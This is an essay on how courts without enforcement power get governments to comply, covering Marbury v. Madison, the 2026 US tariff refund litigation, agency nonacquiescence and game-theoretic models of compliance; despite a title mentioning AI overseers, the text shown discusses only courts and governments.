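# Judicial review: how courts without force constrain governments, and whether weak overseers of AI could do the same

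## What power does a court have over a government?

Judicial review is a court's power to hold a law or government act unlawful and refuse to give it effect. Courts in most democracies have this power in some form. An American trial judge can halt a presidential policy within days of its announcement, and a European constitutional court can strike down a statute that parliament passed by a wide margin. Yet these judges command no soldiers and control no budget, and the officials who must carry out their rulings often work for the government that lost the case.

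Alexander Hamilton (1788) gave the classic description of the courts' weakness in *The Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, which leaves the judiciary with "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Judges need the executive's help even to give a judgment effect. Hamilton found this reassuring, because a branch that weak could endanger liberty only in union with one of the others. He worried that judges would become dependent on those branches, so he wanted them to keep their posts for as long as they behaved well. He barely touched the harder question of why an executive would help enforce a judgment against itself.

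### What courts review, and which courts do it

Hamilton argued that courts can review statutes because the legislature's power is delegated. The people grant it limited powers through the constitution, so a statute that exceeds those powers is void. When a statute conflicts with the constitution, a judge has to apply one of them and should choose the one with higher authority. Hamilton denied that this puts judges above legislators. He reasoned that the people are above both, and that the judge is putting the people's will, as set out in the constitution, ahead of their representatives' will. Some objected that judges might pass off their own wishes as constitutional law. Hamilton replied that judges could do the same when interpreting any statute, so the objection, if it proved anything, would prove that there should be no judges separate from the legislature.

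Review of executive acts is more limited. A legislature gives a minister or agency certain powers, and the court decides whether the official stayed within them and followed a fair procedure, but does not remake the decision itself. British courts can quash a minister's decision, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If they find an Act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, they can only declare it so and leave Parliament to respond. American courts review both statutes and executive acts.

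In the United States, Canada, Australia and India, ordinary courts handle judicial review alongside contract disputes and criminal trials. US federal judges must wait for an injured party to sue before they can rule on a policy. In 1920, Austria and Czechoslovakia adopted a different design, which lawyers associate with the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. Under this design, a single constitutional court rules on statutes, and other courts refer their doubts to it. Many constitutional courts of this type also hear challenges from politicians before a statute has harmed anyone. The difference probably affects whether governments obey rulings. An injured plaintiff has a strong reason to check whether the government complies and to return to court if it doesn't, whereas a court that annuls a statute at the opposition's request may have to wait for parliament to write a lawful replacement.

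### One order, and the people who carried it out

Courts depend on many other people to carry out their rulings, as a dispute over US import taxes shows. President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on goods from most countries, importers brought more than 2,500 lawsuits, and the Supreme Court held the tariffs illegal. By then the government had collected about $166 billion, as Mae Anderson (2026) reported in *As US Customs refines its tariff refund system*. The ruling did not by itself refund any of that money.

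In March 2026 Richard Eaton, a judge on the Court of International Trade, ordered Customs and Border Protection, the agency that collects the taxes, to build a system through which all importers of record could claim refunds. A court order to do something or stop doing it is called an injunction. In urgent cases a judge may begin with a temporary restraining order, follow it with a preliminary injunction that keeps things as they are during the lawsuit, and issue a permanent injunction at the end. Judges can also declare a policy unlawful or set it aside without ordering anyone to act. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) that only an injunction exposes officials to contempt, because it applies to them directly, while setting aside a policy affects only the policy.

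Customs staff opened the refund system on April 20, starting with importers whose tax bills were not yet final. By June 1 they had accepted claims worth $89.6 billion. Customs then had to direct the Treasury to pay, and Treasury officials had to send the money. All of these officials work for the executive, as do the government's lawyers. When Eaton summoned the head of Customs, Rodney Scott, to explain the timetable, the Justice Department asked to send a deputy instead and then appealed. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit suspended the summons, and Eaton agreed to hear from a less senior official.

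The department also appealed the refund order itself, arguing that only companies that had sued could claim. By August its lawyers were relying on a Supreme Court limit on blanket injunctions, Anderson later reported in *Trump administration invokes birthright citizenship Supreme Court case in appeal* (2026). Repayment continued in the meantime, with nearly $100 billion in refunds processed by that month, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?* In November lawyers for a class of importers asked for automatic payment to everyone eligible (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). The executive was therefore processing refunds while using the ordinary legal process to contest who else should get one.

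If Customs had refused, Eaton would have needed other officials to enforce his order. Contempt is a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so a judge may fine or jail a person until they obey. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience and requires a prosecution unless the offence happens in front of the judge. The judge must normally ask the government's own attorneys to prosecute, and appoints another lawyer if they decline. The president can pardon a criminal contempt but not a civil one. The judge relies on the US marshals to jail anyone for either kind.

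The U.S. marshals are the clearest example of Hamilton's problem. Congress created their office in 1789 to carry out the courts' lawful orders, but the president appointed them and could remove them at will, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Broad Range of Authority*. Executive oversight stayed loose until 1861, when Congress put the marshals under the Attorney General, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*. They remain in the Justice Department today. A statute requires them to execute all lawful court orders, and Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* argues that this duty overrides any contrary instruction from the president. That reading of the statute seems right, but it is uncertain whether a marshal would follow a judge's order if the Attorney General ordered otherwise. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*,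 points out that judges also have a rarely used authority to appoint their own deputies in place of the marshals.

Enforcing a court order can depend on a long chain of officials. A president can interrupt that chain at many points, but each time someone must be willing to defy the court. The law professors Morrison and Pildes, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Could courts run out of options if federal officials defy court orders?*, stress that defiance is never a single decision. A president who continues to defy a court may have to draw more and more officials, including marshals, into violating the law.

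### Obeying the order and keeping the policy

A government can obey every order it receives and still continue a practice that judges have held unlawful. Suppose a court of appeals rules that an agency used the wrong method to deny one person's benefits. The agency pays that person, then applies the same method to the next claimant. Lawyers call this nonacquiescence. Barczewski (2023), in *Agency Nonacquiescence*, distinguishes it from disobedience by who was a party to the case. An agency risks contempt if it ignores an order in the case where the court issued it, but if it rejects the court's reasoning when dealing with other people, it mostly risks losing again in court.

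American law gives federal agencies some room to keep a legal position that an appeals court has rejected. Each federal appeals court except the Federal Circuit covers a region, called a circuit, and its rulings do not bind the others. A private defendant who loses on an issue may be unable to contest it again when a new plaintiff sues, but the Supreme Court exempted the federal government from that rule in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). An agency can therefore reasonably keep its position in circuits where the appeals court has not yet ruled. Keeping it inside the circuit that ruled against the agency is much harder to defend, because the same court will hear the next appeal. *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (Estreicher and Revesz, 1989) defended even this in some circumstances. The usual argument for it is that an agency must run one uniform national programme until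 the courts settle on one reading of the law.

The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, applied that argument broadly. Until 1985 it directed its adjudicators not to treat conflicting decisions of lower federal courts as binding in future cases. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in the western United States, held twice that the agency could not cut benefits without evidence that a person's condition had improved. The agency announced that it would honour those rulings for the people who had won them but keep its old policy for everyone else, including other claimants in the same circuit. The burden fell on people who could not afford to sue. Then a group of claimants brought a class action that made everyone affected in the circuit a party. Once the trial judge issued an injunction covering the class, the agency could not continue the policy there without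 disobeying a court order. The appeals court upheld most of the injunction. Congress considered restricting the agency's practice, known as nonacquiescence, in 1984 but dropped the idea.

The reach of a court order decides how much a government can keep after losing, which is why there is a fight over who may claim a tariff refund. In mid-2025 the Trump administration adopted a policy of holding immigrants without bond hearings, which raises the same issue. In *Politico Buries the Lede in Analysis of 'Trump's Mandatory Detention Policy'*, written for an advocacy group, Arthur (2026) repeats a count of 308 district judges who had ruled against the policy in more than 1,600 cases. He answers that their individual opinions have little or no value as precedent. He has a point on the law, since one trial judge's decision does not bind another. But that rule left detainees to win release one petition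 at a time, and Bloomberg Government, in *ICE Detainees Successfully 'Swarm' Courts Seeking Due Process*, described courts flooded with their cases.

In November 2025 a federal judge in California tried to resolve this by certifying a nationwide class. The Akron Legal News reported uneven results, noting that the immigration judges who hold bond hearings are Justice Department employees. Appeals courts carry more weight, and eight of them had ruled against the policy by the time of the Third Circuit's 2026 decision, according to the ACLU of New Jersey, which helped bring one of the cases. If the government kept applying the policy to new detainees in those circuits, it would be engaging in the kind of nonacquiescence that judges condemned in the 1980s.

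### Who has the last word on the constitution

The distinction between a judgment and its reasoning matters even more in an old dispute about constitutional interpretation. Judicial supremacy is the view that the Supreme Court's readings of the Constitution bind every other official. The justices claimed this authority in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), a school desegregation case, when they called their interpretations the supreme law of the land. Departmentalism, which Thomas Jefferson and James Madison both supported, is the view that each branch interprets the Constitution for itself.

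Richard Fallon's *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* (2018) illustrates departmentalism with the Alien and Sedition Acts, which made false and malicious criticism of the president a crime. Congress passed them, a president signed them, and lower courts upheld the prosecutions. A later president who thought the Acts unconstitutional could still drop the pending cases and pardon the people juries had convicted, without disobeying any court. A departmentalist can accept judicial finality, the principle that a decision settles the dispute between the parties even when one of them is the president, and deny only that the court's reasoning governs anyone else.

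Fallon doubts that even finality is absolute. He imagines the Supreme Court forbidding a president to impose special screening on Muslims entering the country, and then ordering a president to invade Iran. He would hope for impeachment if the president defied the first order, but would hope that Congress and the public supported a president who defied the second. Most people would probably agree with him, and if so, they do not believe that an order binds merely because a court issued it. Fallon concludes, with some reluctance, that American judicial review works within "politically constructed bounds", because judges normally speak with authority only by keeping to what other political actors will accept. This description is persuasive, but it does not explain what sets the bounds or why they sometimes hold against a president who plainly wants to cross them.

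### Three explanations of obedience

The most familiar explanation for why governments obey courts is public support. Vanberg (2009), in *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency*, notes that most constitutional courts have few means of forcing compliance, and argues that the pressure comes from voters. If people believe that a court is entitled to decide, a government that ignores it may lose votes at the next election. The Federal Judicial Center's *Executive Enforcement of Judicial Orders* likewise attributes the generally good American record of compliance to respect for courts as fair arbiters. The electoral threat works only if voters notice the defiance and mind it more than they wanted the policy that the court blocked.

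Other scholars point to the self-interest of political elites. Landau (2016) argues in *Political Support and Structural Constitutional Law* that courts do better in disputes over the structure of government when other political and social actors support them. Politicians can have selfish reasons for giving that support. Tara Leigh Grove (2018) notes in *The Power of "So-Called Judges"* that a president whose controversial measure fails in court can claim credit for trying, blame the judges and avoid the consequences of carrying it out. Hamilton described a longer-term interest when he wrote that no man can be sure he will not be tomorrow's victim of the injustice he profits from today. By that reasoning, a ruling group could obey courts even when the public isn't paying attention, but its obedience should weaken once it stops expecting to lose power.

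Grove attributes much of the government's compliance with court orders to a norm among officials. In early 2017 one district judge in Washington State suspended Trump's ban on entry from seven mostly Muslim countries, a week after Trump signed it. Although Trump derided him as a "so-called judge", the Department of Homeland Security complied at once. Grove, who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks its lawyers help explain this, because they need judges to trust them in the next case and their training keeps many of them from seeing defiance as an option. She expected federal compliance to continue for the foreseeable future, but she was writing before the disputes that began in 2025.

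Grove also calls the norm fragile because it is young. Her paper *The Origins (and Fragility) of Judicial Independence* (2018) shows that many officials once thought it legitimate, even desirable, to curb the courts in ways their successors considered unthinkable. In her account, officials made a habit of obeying federal court orders only after the civil rights movement, when the southern governors who had blocked desegregation, once regional heroes, came to be seen as villains and later politicians did not want to resemble them.

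## How did the US Supreme Court acquire the power of review?

Presidents were not yet in the habit of obeying the Supreme Court when it first struck down an act of Congress, in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). The Constitution does not mention a power to void statutes, and the Court had little prestige to help it claim one. Its justices had no offices and met in a small room on the first floor of the Capitol, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Case that Made the Court*. The secretary of state had already ignored the justices once in this case, so they had good reason to expect him to do so again.

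### A fight over judges

In the election of 1800, President John Adams's party, the Federalists, lost the presidency and Congress. They spent their last weeks in power filling the courts. Adams made his secretary of state, John Marshall, chief justice. Congress passed the Judiciary Act of 1801, which created separate circuit courts with their own judges and freed the Supreme Court justices from "riding circuit", traveling by horse or carriage to hear cases around the country. Adams also appointed justices of the peace for the District of Columbia. He signed their commissions, the documents that certify an appointment, and Marshall sealed them but did not deliver them all. Thomas Jefferson found the rest on a table at the State Department when he took office in March 1801, and forbade anyone to send them out.

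William Marbury and three other men asked the Supreme Court that December for a writ of mandamus, an order telling an official to perform a legal duty. The Court told James Madison, Jefferson's secretary of state, to explain why it should not issue one. Madison ignored the request, according to Annenberg Classroom.

Jefferson's party, then called the Republicans, now controlled Congress and used it against the judges, as Knight and Epstein describe in *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy* (1996). In January 1802 Jefferson asked Congress to repeal the 1801 Act. The repeal passed in March, abolishing the new judgeships and sending the justices back on circuit. Historians disagree about whether Marbury's lawsuit provoked the repeal or Jefferson had wanted it all along. Republicans then worried that the Court would strike the repeal down, so in April they cancelled its sittings for the rest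 of the year. The justices did not meet as a court for fourteen months. James Monroe, an ally, warned Jefferson that cancelling the sittings would suggest Republicans distrusted their own case. One Federalist asked what would stop Congress from closing the Court for ten or twenty years if it could do so for fourteen months.

Marshall doubted that the Constitution allowed the justices to serve on circuit courts, and wrote to his colleagues about whether to refuse. All of them except Samuel Chase thought refusal too dangerous. They served, and three of them, including Marshall, dismissed Federalist challenges to the repeal. Charles Lee, who was also Marbury's lawyer, lost *Stuart v. Laird* before Marshall and appealed to the full Supreme Court.

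Days before the Court heard both cases in February 1803, Jefferson sent Congress evidence against John Pickering, a Federalist trial judge who was mentally ill and an alcoholic. The House of Representatives can impeach a judge, meaning formally accuse him, and the Senate can then try and remove him. Federalists believed Chase would be next, followed by Marshall.

### A ruling with no order in it

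At the hearing, Lee had trouble proving that the commissions had ever existed. The Senate refused to release its record of the appointments, and two State Department clerks objected to testifying, according to the official report of *Marbury v. Madison*. Levi Lincoln, the attorney general, had been acting secretary of state when the commissions went missing. He asked for the questions in writing and a night to think about them. The next day he testified that he had seen signed and sealed commissions but could not recall whether Marbury's was among them. He did not want to say what had become of them, and the justices did not require him to. Since the administration was reluctant even to confirm that the commissions existed, it was unlikely to hand them over.

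Marshall wrote the opinion for a 4–0 Court. He addressed three questions in order, as the transcript in the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)* shows.

Chief Justice Marshall first concluded that Marbury had a right to the commission. The president had made the appointment by signing the commission, and the secretary of state had completed the commission by adding the seal.

He then asked whether the law gave Marbury a remedy. Marshall wrote that where the Constitution leaves a matter to the president's discretion, officials who carry out the president's wishes can be held accountable only through politics. But where a statute assigns an official a specific duty and someone's rights depend on it, as Marbury's did, the injured person can go to court.

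The remaining question was whether the Supreme Court could help him. Mandamus was the correct writ, and section 13 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 authorised the Court to issue it to federal officials. However, the Constitution lists the cases that may begin in the Supreme Court, chiefly those involving ambassadors or states, and gives it other federal cases on appeal. Marbury had brought his case directly to the Court. Marshall read the list as complete, which meant that Congress could not add to it and that section 13 conflicted with the Constitution. He then gave much the same reasons as Hamilton for following the Constitution over the statute. The Court refused to issue the writ, and Marbury never got his commission.

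The reasoning was open to attack. Lee had argued that nothing in the Constitution stopped Congress from adding to the list. Courts also normally settle their jurisdiction first, and if Marshall had done so, he would have had no need to say that the administration had broken the law. Jefferson still resented this in 1822, when he called that part of the opinion "merely an obiter dissertation", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision.

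Jefferson could complain about the ruling, but he had nothing to disobey, because his side had won and Madison could keep the commission. The provision that Marshall struck down had given power to the Court itself, so the justices could carry out their ruling by declining to act, without help from a marshal or a clerk. Jefferson would also have found it awkward to fight the ruling on section 13, since he would have had to argue that the Court had the authority to give orders to his secretary of state.

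### *Stuart v. Laird* and the impeachments

Jefferson had much more at stake in *Stuart v. Laird*. A ruling against the repeal would have revived the courts that the Federalists had filled with their own judges. On 2 March 1803, six days after *Marbury*, the Court upheld the repeal. It reasoned partly that the justices had ridden circuit for years without objection, so it was too late to call the practice unconstitutional. Republican newspapers were at first delighted with both results, and some historians think the surprise of *Stuart* explains the mild reaction to *Marbury*.

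The House impeached Pickering on the same day, and the Senate removed him a year later. Chase became the next target when he denounced the Republicans to a grand jury in May 1803, and the House impeached him in March 1804. Marshall was so alarmed that he suggested in a letter to Chase that Congress should be able to reverse judges' legal opinions instead of removing the judges, which would have given up most of the power he had claimed in *Marbury*.

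The Senate acquitted Chase on 1 March 1805. His prosecutors had handled the case badly. But the constitutional historian Robert McCloskey, whom Knight and Epstein quote, thought the acquittal came mainly because Marshall's Court had done so little to anger senators that many, including some Republicans, were unwilling to destroy the judges' independence. If he was right, *Stuart* helped protect the Court two years after the justices decided it.

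### The conflict as a game

Game theory studies choices in which each person's best move depends on what the others do. The political scientist Robert Lowry Clinton applied it to *Marbury* in a 1994 article. According to Knight and Epstein, Clinton treated three moves as crucial: Jefferson withholds the commission, Marshall rules, and Jefferson responds. *Applications*, a University of Georgia lecture, works through a game with the same structure. The payoffs below come from the lecture and range from 0 for a player's worst outcome to 4 for the best.

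| Outcome | Jefferson | Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson delivers the commission without a fight | 1 | 2 |
| Marshall orders delivery and Jefferson complies | 0 | 4 |
| Marshall orders delivery and Jefferson refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Marshall issues no order and upholds section 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Marshall issues no order and strikes down section 13 | 3 | 3 |

We can solve this game by starting from the last move. If Marshall orders delivery, Jefferson will refuse, because refusing gets him 2 and complying gets him 0. Marshall would then get 0. He would get 1 by upholding section 13 without issuing an order and 3 by striking it down, so he strikes it down. Jefferson can foresee this, so he withholds the commission, which gets him 3 instead of the 1 he would get by delivering it. If Jefferson had preferred complying to refusing, Marshall would have issued the order and got his favourite outcome.

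Knight and Epstein think a three-move game leaves out too much of what Jefferson and Marshall were fighting over. Their game has the same two players, but it includes Congress as a probability that it would remove Marshall if Jefferson tried to impeach him. Jefferson moves first, and can accept the Court's decision to hear *Marbury*, repeal the 1801 Act or impeach Marshall. If he chooses repeal, Marshall rules on it while on circuit. Unless Jefferson then impeaches him at once, Marshall decides *Marbury* and rules on the repeal again, both with the full Court. Jefferson then decides whether to accept the results.

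Four things determine the payoffs: whether judicial review takes hold (R), whether the repeal fails (S), whether Federalists get the disputed commissions (C) and whether an impeachment fails (I). Each counts as +1 if the answer is yes, −1 if it is no and 0 if nothing changes or nobody tries. The weights reflect what Knight and Epstein think each man cared about most. They ran the game twice because Jefferson's writings leave his view of judicial review unclear:

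- Marshall: 3R + 2S + C + I
- Jefferson in game A, where he opposes judicial review: −R − 3S − 2C − I
- Jefferson in game B, where he favours it: R − 3S − 2C − I

The actual outcome gives Marshall a payoff of 0 and Jefferson a payoff of 4 in game A or 6 in game B. Knight and Epstein assume that removing Marshall would have stopped judicial review from taking hold. In game A, successful impeachment raises Jefferson's payoff from 4 to 7, so he tries it if he thinks the chance of success is above one in four. In game B, it lowers his payoff from 6 to 5, so he leaves Marshall alone. But if Marshall had struck down the repeal in *Stuart*, Jefferson would have got 0 in game B by accepting the ruling and 5 by removing Marshall, which would have left Marshall with −7.

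Only game B reproduces the historical events, and only when Jefferson and Marshall both think that impeachment would probably succeed. Knight and Epstein conclude that Jefferson favoured judicial review and that Marshall knew it. They think Clinton makes a good case for the same view of Jefferson, but they disagree with him about how much of the conflict the game must include, which affects which ruling matters most. In a game that ends with Jefferson's response to *Marbury*, Marshall escapes by striking down section 13. In the longer game, upholding the repeal saves him, and judicial review survives because Jefferson could accept it.

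Knight and Epstein are right to bring in *Stuart*, but their inference about Jefferson's private views is weak because it rests on a difference of one point and on the assumption that judicial review would have fallen with Marshall. Their list of Marshall's possible moves is also odd. It includes ordering delivery while striking down section 13, although he had no authority to give that order without section 13. The move most people at the time expected, upholding section 13 and ordering delivery, is missing. Knight and Epstein also hold the odds of impeachment fixed, whereas in McCloskey's account the Court's mild rulings made removal less likely.

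Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003), objects more broadly that politicians in both games are short-sighted, reacting to each ruling in isolation. Impeaching judges or cutting their jurisdiction weakens a court in every later case, including cases where the politicians would have liked its help. Some Republican senators may have had this in mind when they voted to acquit Chase, but neither game includes this consideration.

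### Fame came later

Revisionist historians doubt that *Marbury* established judicial review. *Making a Mountain Out of a Molehill?* (Whittington and Rinderle, 2012) explains that state and lower federal courts had already reviewed statutes, and that the Supreme Court had considered the constitutionality of federal laws in a handful of earlier cases. In 1792 five of the six justices, sitting on circuit courts, objected to a pensions law that gave judges non-judicial work. *Judicial Supremacy and Our Two Constitutions* (Clinton, 2020), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Marshall claimed only a narrow power, covering laws about the courts' own work and laws that plainly violated the Constitution. It adds that courts did not cite *Marbury* as authority for judicial review until 1887.

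Whittington and Rinderle checked this by collecting citations from federal and state courts. They found that nineteenth-century lawyers knew *Marbury* well, but mostly as a case about commissions, jurisdiction and mandamus. Only 8 percent of the Supreme Court's citations to it in the century after the decision concerned judicial review. The share was about twice as high in state courts and federal circuit courts, so Clinton overstated how rarely courts cited *Marbury* for judicial review. Most of those state and circuit court citations came late in the century, however. After *Cooper v. Aaron* in 1958, the Supreme Court's share was 43 percent.

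The revisionists are persuasive about Marbury's fame, but "nothing new" goes too far. During the 1802 debates over repealing the Judiciary Act of 1801, some Republicans who had once wanted judges to strike down the Alien and Sedition Acts denied that judges had that power. Marshall was defending a familiar idea after the party in power had turned against it.

The Court's later record fits the revisionist account better than the heroic one. The justices did not strike down another federal statute until *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857, when they held that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, and even then they did not invoke *Marbury*. Whittington, drawing on Mark Graber's work, points out that the Court did in effect hold some federal land grants unconstitutional in the 54 years between the two cases. Congress sometimes granted the same western land to two different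 people, and the Court protected the first owner. Congress lost very little from these rulings.

The justices were bolder with the states, whose laws they began striking down in 1810. In disputes with states, they could hope for the president's support. James Madison had not answered the Court when he was secretary of state, but as president in 1809 he refused to side with Pennsylvania's governor, who was resisting a federal court order. Madison replied that the law required the president to enforce the Supreme Court's decrees.

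The long gap makes *Marbury* poor evidence that a court can make a hostile government obey, though it does not prove that the justices were afraid of Congress, since they may have found few federal laws to object to. The case supports a narrower conclusion, that a weak court can gain authority by claiming a power when using it does not hurt the stronger side. Jefferson had little reason to contest a ruling that let him keep the commissions. His acceptance left later judges with a precedent, but they did not yet know whether a president would respect it when he stood to lose.

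## Why would a government obey a ruling it could ignore?

Jefferson could accept *Marbury* because he lost almost nothing by it. But a government that loses in court is usually told to give up something it wants, which it can often keep by ignoring the judges or only appearing to comply. Political scientists have built formal models of this choice. The models reduce the dispute to a few players and quantities, so a reader can see which assumptions lead to obedience and decide whether to believe them.

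### The price of evasion

Georg Vanberg published a model in 2001 that much later work builds on, and expanded it in a 2005 book. Suppose a court strikes down a policy. The government can comply, or it can evade the ruling by passing much the same law again or by quietly carrying on. In the simplest version, three quantities decide the matter:

- v is what the policy is worth to the government.
- t is the chance that voters notice the evasion. Vanberg calls this transparency.
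- b is the cost of public backlash if they do notice. It rises with public support for the court.

The government evades when v is greater than t × b, the backlash it should expect. The table shows t × b and what the government does when v is 3.

| | Voters will probably notice (t = 0.8) | Voters will probably not notice (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Popular court (b = 10) | 8, complies | 2, evades |
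| Court with modest support (b = 4) | 3.2, complies | 0.8, evades |
| Unpopular court (b = 2) | 1.6, evades | 0.4, evades |

Because t and b are multiplied, a court needs both public attention and public support. If either is missing, the government can ignore the ruling, however strong the other is.

Judges can make the same calculation, but they have to guess v. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The popular court then expects obedience 80 percent of the time on a visible issue and 20 percent on an obscure one. If judges gain as much from an obeyed ruling as they lose from an ignored one, they will strike down a law only when they think compliance is more likely than not. They will let the obscure law stand even if they are sure it is unconstitutional. Because of this anticipated non-compliance, a court can have all its rulings obeyed by avoiding those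 it expects the government to ignore.

In some real disputes, only one of t and b failed. Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany*, describes how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 1992 struck down a fixed subsidy for every party with at least 2 percent of the vote. Parliament's 1994 replacement paid parties one Deutschmark per vote and an extra 0.30 for each of the first five million votes, which was nearly equivalent to the fixed subsidy. Fifteen Social Democrats publicly refused to vote for it, and the federal president delayed signing it. But t was still low, because party finance is dull and the parties best placed to alert voters were the ones collecting the money.

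In 1995, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Bavaria could not require crucifixes in public classrooms. The ruling was widely known in Bavaria, but the public anger was directed at the judges. More than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and over 700,000 signed a petition. The public backlash that is supposed to protect a court instead helped the government. The Bavarian parliament passed a new rule that kept a cross in every classroom and promised objecting parents an unspecified compromise. By the end of the year, a Swiss newspaper found that almost nothing had changed in the schools.

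In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court banned the one-house legislative veto, which let a single chamber of Congress cancel an agency's decision without passing a law. Both elected branches preferred to evade the ruling. Vanberg cites Louis Fisher's count of more than 200 new statutes containing a legislative veto in the following decade, which Fisher attributed to practical bargains between the branches. Agencies got the powers they wanted and Congress kept some control over them, so neither had much reason to complain to voters.

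The model assumes that the government could lose an election. Under secure one-party rule, b is close to zero however much people admire the judges. But a national leader can also enforce a court's rulings. When Russia's regional governments kept ignoring its Constitutional Court, Vladimir Putin pushed through a law in 2001 that set deadlines for compliance. Its penalties applied to regional governments but not federal institutions, so the court gained an enforcer only against Putin's rivals.

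### Why governments provoke popular courts

It seems odd for a government to pass a law it can foresee judges will strike down. Ignorance of past rulings is a poor explanation. *The political dynamics of constitutional review* (Schroeder 2018) reports a senior German official as saying that two ministries check every bill against the constitutional court's past decisions, and that politicians will take a risk where those decisions leave room for doubt.

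Schroeder explains the gamble by adding time to the model. Years may pass between a law and the ruling on it, and the government may have left office by then. The chance that it is still in office is r. If it is still in office and cares enough about the issue, it will evade the ruling. The government gains 1 from keeping the policy and loses c in reputation if it loses in court. The judges lose 1 if they uphold a law they think unconstitutional. If they strike it down, they lose k from political attacks, and another 1 if the government brings the law back.

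A government that cares enough will therefore pass the law when r is greater than c, and judges who know this will strike it down as long as r + k is below 1. If c = 0.3, k = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the government expects to gain 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it passes the law. The judges expect to lose 0.8 by striking it down and 1 by upholding it, so they strike it down. Both sides have acted sensibly, yet the law will probably come back. If the case moves quickly and r is 0.9, the judges would lose 1.1 by striking down the law, so they uphold it. If r is only 0.2, the government expects to lose 0.1 by passing the law, so it chooses a safer policy from the start.

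Schroeder concludes that courts have more freedom when they rule long after a law has passed, and are weakest in the disputes that dominate the news. Publicity makes voters more likely to notice evasion, so people usually hope it will help judges, but the most public disputes are often the ones the government most wants to win. Schroeder's argument also depends on a new government not wanting to revive the old one's policy, and in the party finance case, any likely successor would have wanted the money too.

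### Rulings that leave room for evasion

Judges who fear defiance can write a vague ruling instead of retreating. Officials implement vague opinions less reliably than clear ones, but Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, argue that judges can be vague deliberately, for two reasons. They may be unsure which policy would work and leave the details to officials who know more, much as legislatures do when they delegate to agencies. Or they may expect defiance and want to hide it.

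The table above shows the trade-off when a clear order makes t 0.8 and a vague one makes it 0.2. If a popular court writes vaguely, expected backlash falls from 8 to 2 and the government stops complying. The government ignores an unpopular court either way, but a vague order spares the court a public humiliation because nobody can say exactly what the government failed to do.

The German court tried something similar after its crucifix ruling. It issued a press release that called the ruling's opening sentence "misformulated" and seemed to narrow the decision to crosses that the state requires, but the protests continued. Vagueness probably works better before a dispute than during one, when everybody has already read the clearer ruling.

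If Staton and Vanberg are right about defiance, opinions should become vaguer as public support for the court falls, even on subjects the judges understand well. If judges are mainly delegating, opinions should be vaguer on more difficult subjects. Either way, counting open violations will miss part of the problem, because a vague order is hard to violate.

### Why voters would side with judges

Vanberg's model takes public support for courts as given. Yet voters may like the policy the court struck down, and most of them cannot tell whether it was constitutional. Matthew Stephenson's *Court of Public Opinion* (2004) explains why they might still punish a government for defying the court. The voters in his model want good laws but cannot easily recognise them, so they treat judges as a source of information, even though they have no attachment to courts.

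The players move in this order:

1. A possible law is either good or bad for voters, who do not know which.
2. The government shows whether it wants the law.
3. The court approves or objects.
4. The government decides whether the law takes effect, with or without the court's approval.
5. Voters keep the government or remove it, still without knowing whether the law was good.

A government that wants to stay in office will do whatever voters reward. Since voters hear one opinion from the government and one from the court, they can respond in six sensible ways, and each produces a different regime:

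- Voters insist on the law whatever anyone thinks of it.
- They reject the law whatever anyone thinks of it.
- They let the government decide and ignore the court.
- They let the court decide and ignore the government.
- They accept the law if either approves.
- They accept the law only if both approve.

A court has a real veto when it can stop a law that the government wants. Otherwise its objections may succeed only when the government was happy to drop the law. Stephenson's condition for a real veto is

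(1 − pj) / (1 − qj) > W × qg / pg

where the symbols mean:

- pg is the chance that the government wants a law that is bad for voters, and qg the chance that it wants a good one.
- pj is the chance that the judges approve a bad law, and qj the chance that they approve a good one.
- W is how far voters lean towards the law before they hear from anyone. It divides the benefit of a good law, times the chance that this law is good, by the harm of a bad law, times the chance that it is bad. Above 1, voters start out in favour.

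The left side is how much more likely the judges are to object to a bad law than to a good one. On the right, qg/pg is how much more likely the government is to want a good law than a bad one, and W accounts for the voters' initial leaning. So voters defend the court when they learn more from its objection than from the government's support, and the difference is large enough to outweigh that leaning.

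In Stephenson's example, W is 1.5, pg is 0.8, qg is 0.9, pj is 0.2 and qj is 0.6. The left side is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which is greater than the right side, 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.69, so the court has its veto.

If there are 100 possible laws, and good and bad laws matter equally, a W of 1.5 means that 60 are good and 40 are bad. The government wants 54 of the good laws and 32 of the bad ones. The judges object to about 22 of those good laws and 26 of those bad ones. Voters do slightly better if all 48 of the laws the judges object to fail, so they punish a government that enacts any of them. The judges are not especially wise, since they object to two in every five good laws, and they are useful only because the government supports nearly everything.

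The same voters would also trust the judges if they approved a law that the government did not want. Courts rarely get to do this, because they normally rule on laws that have already passed. Without the judges' approval, voters know only that the government rejected 6 good laws and 8 bad ones, so they accept its refusal. In practice, then, a law needs the approval of both the government and the court.

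The court wins voters' support only narrowly. If voters like the law a little more, so that W is 2, the right side rises to 2.25 and they back the government. They also back the government if it becomes more discerning and wants only 60 percent of bad laws. In this example, a more trustworthy government can ignore the court more easily, so public trust in government and respect for courts need not go together.

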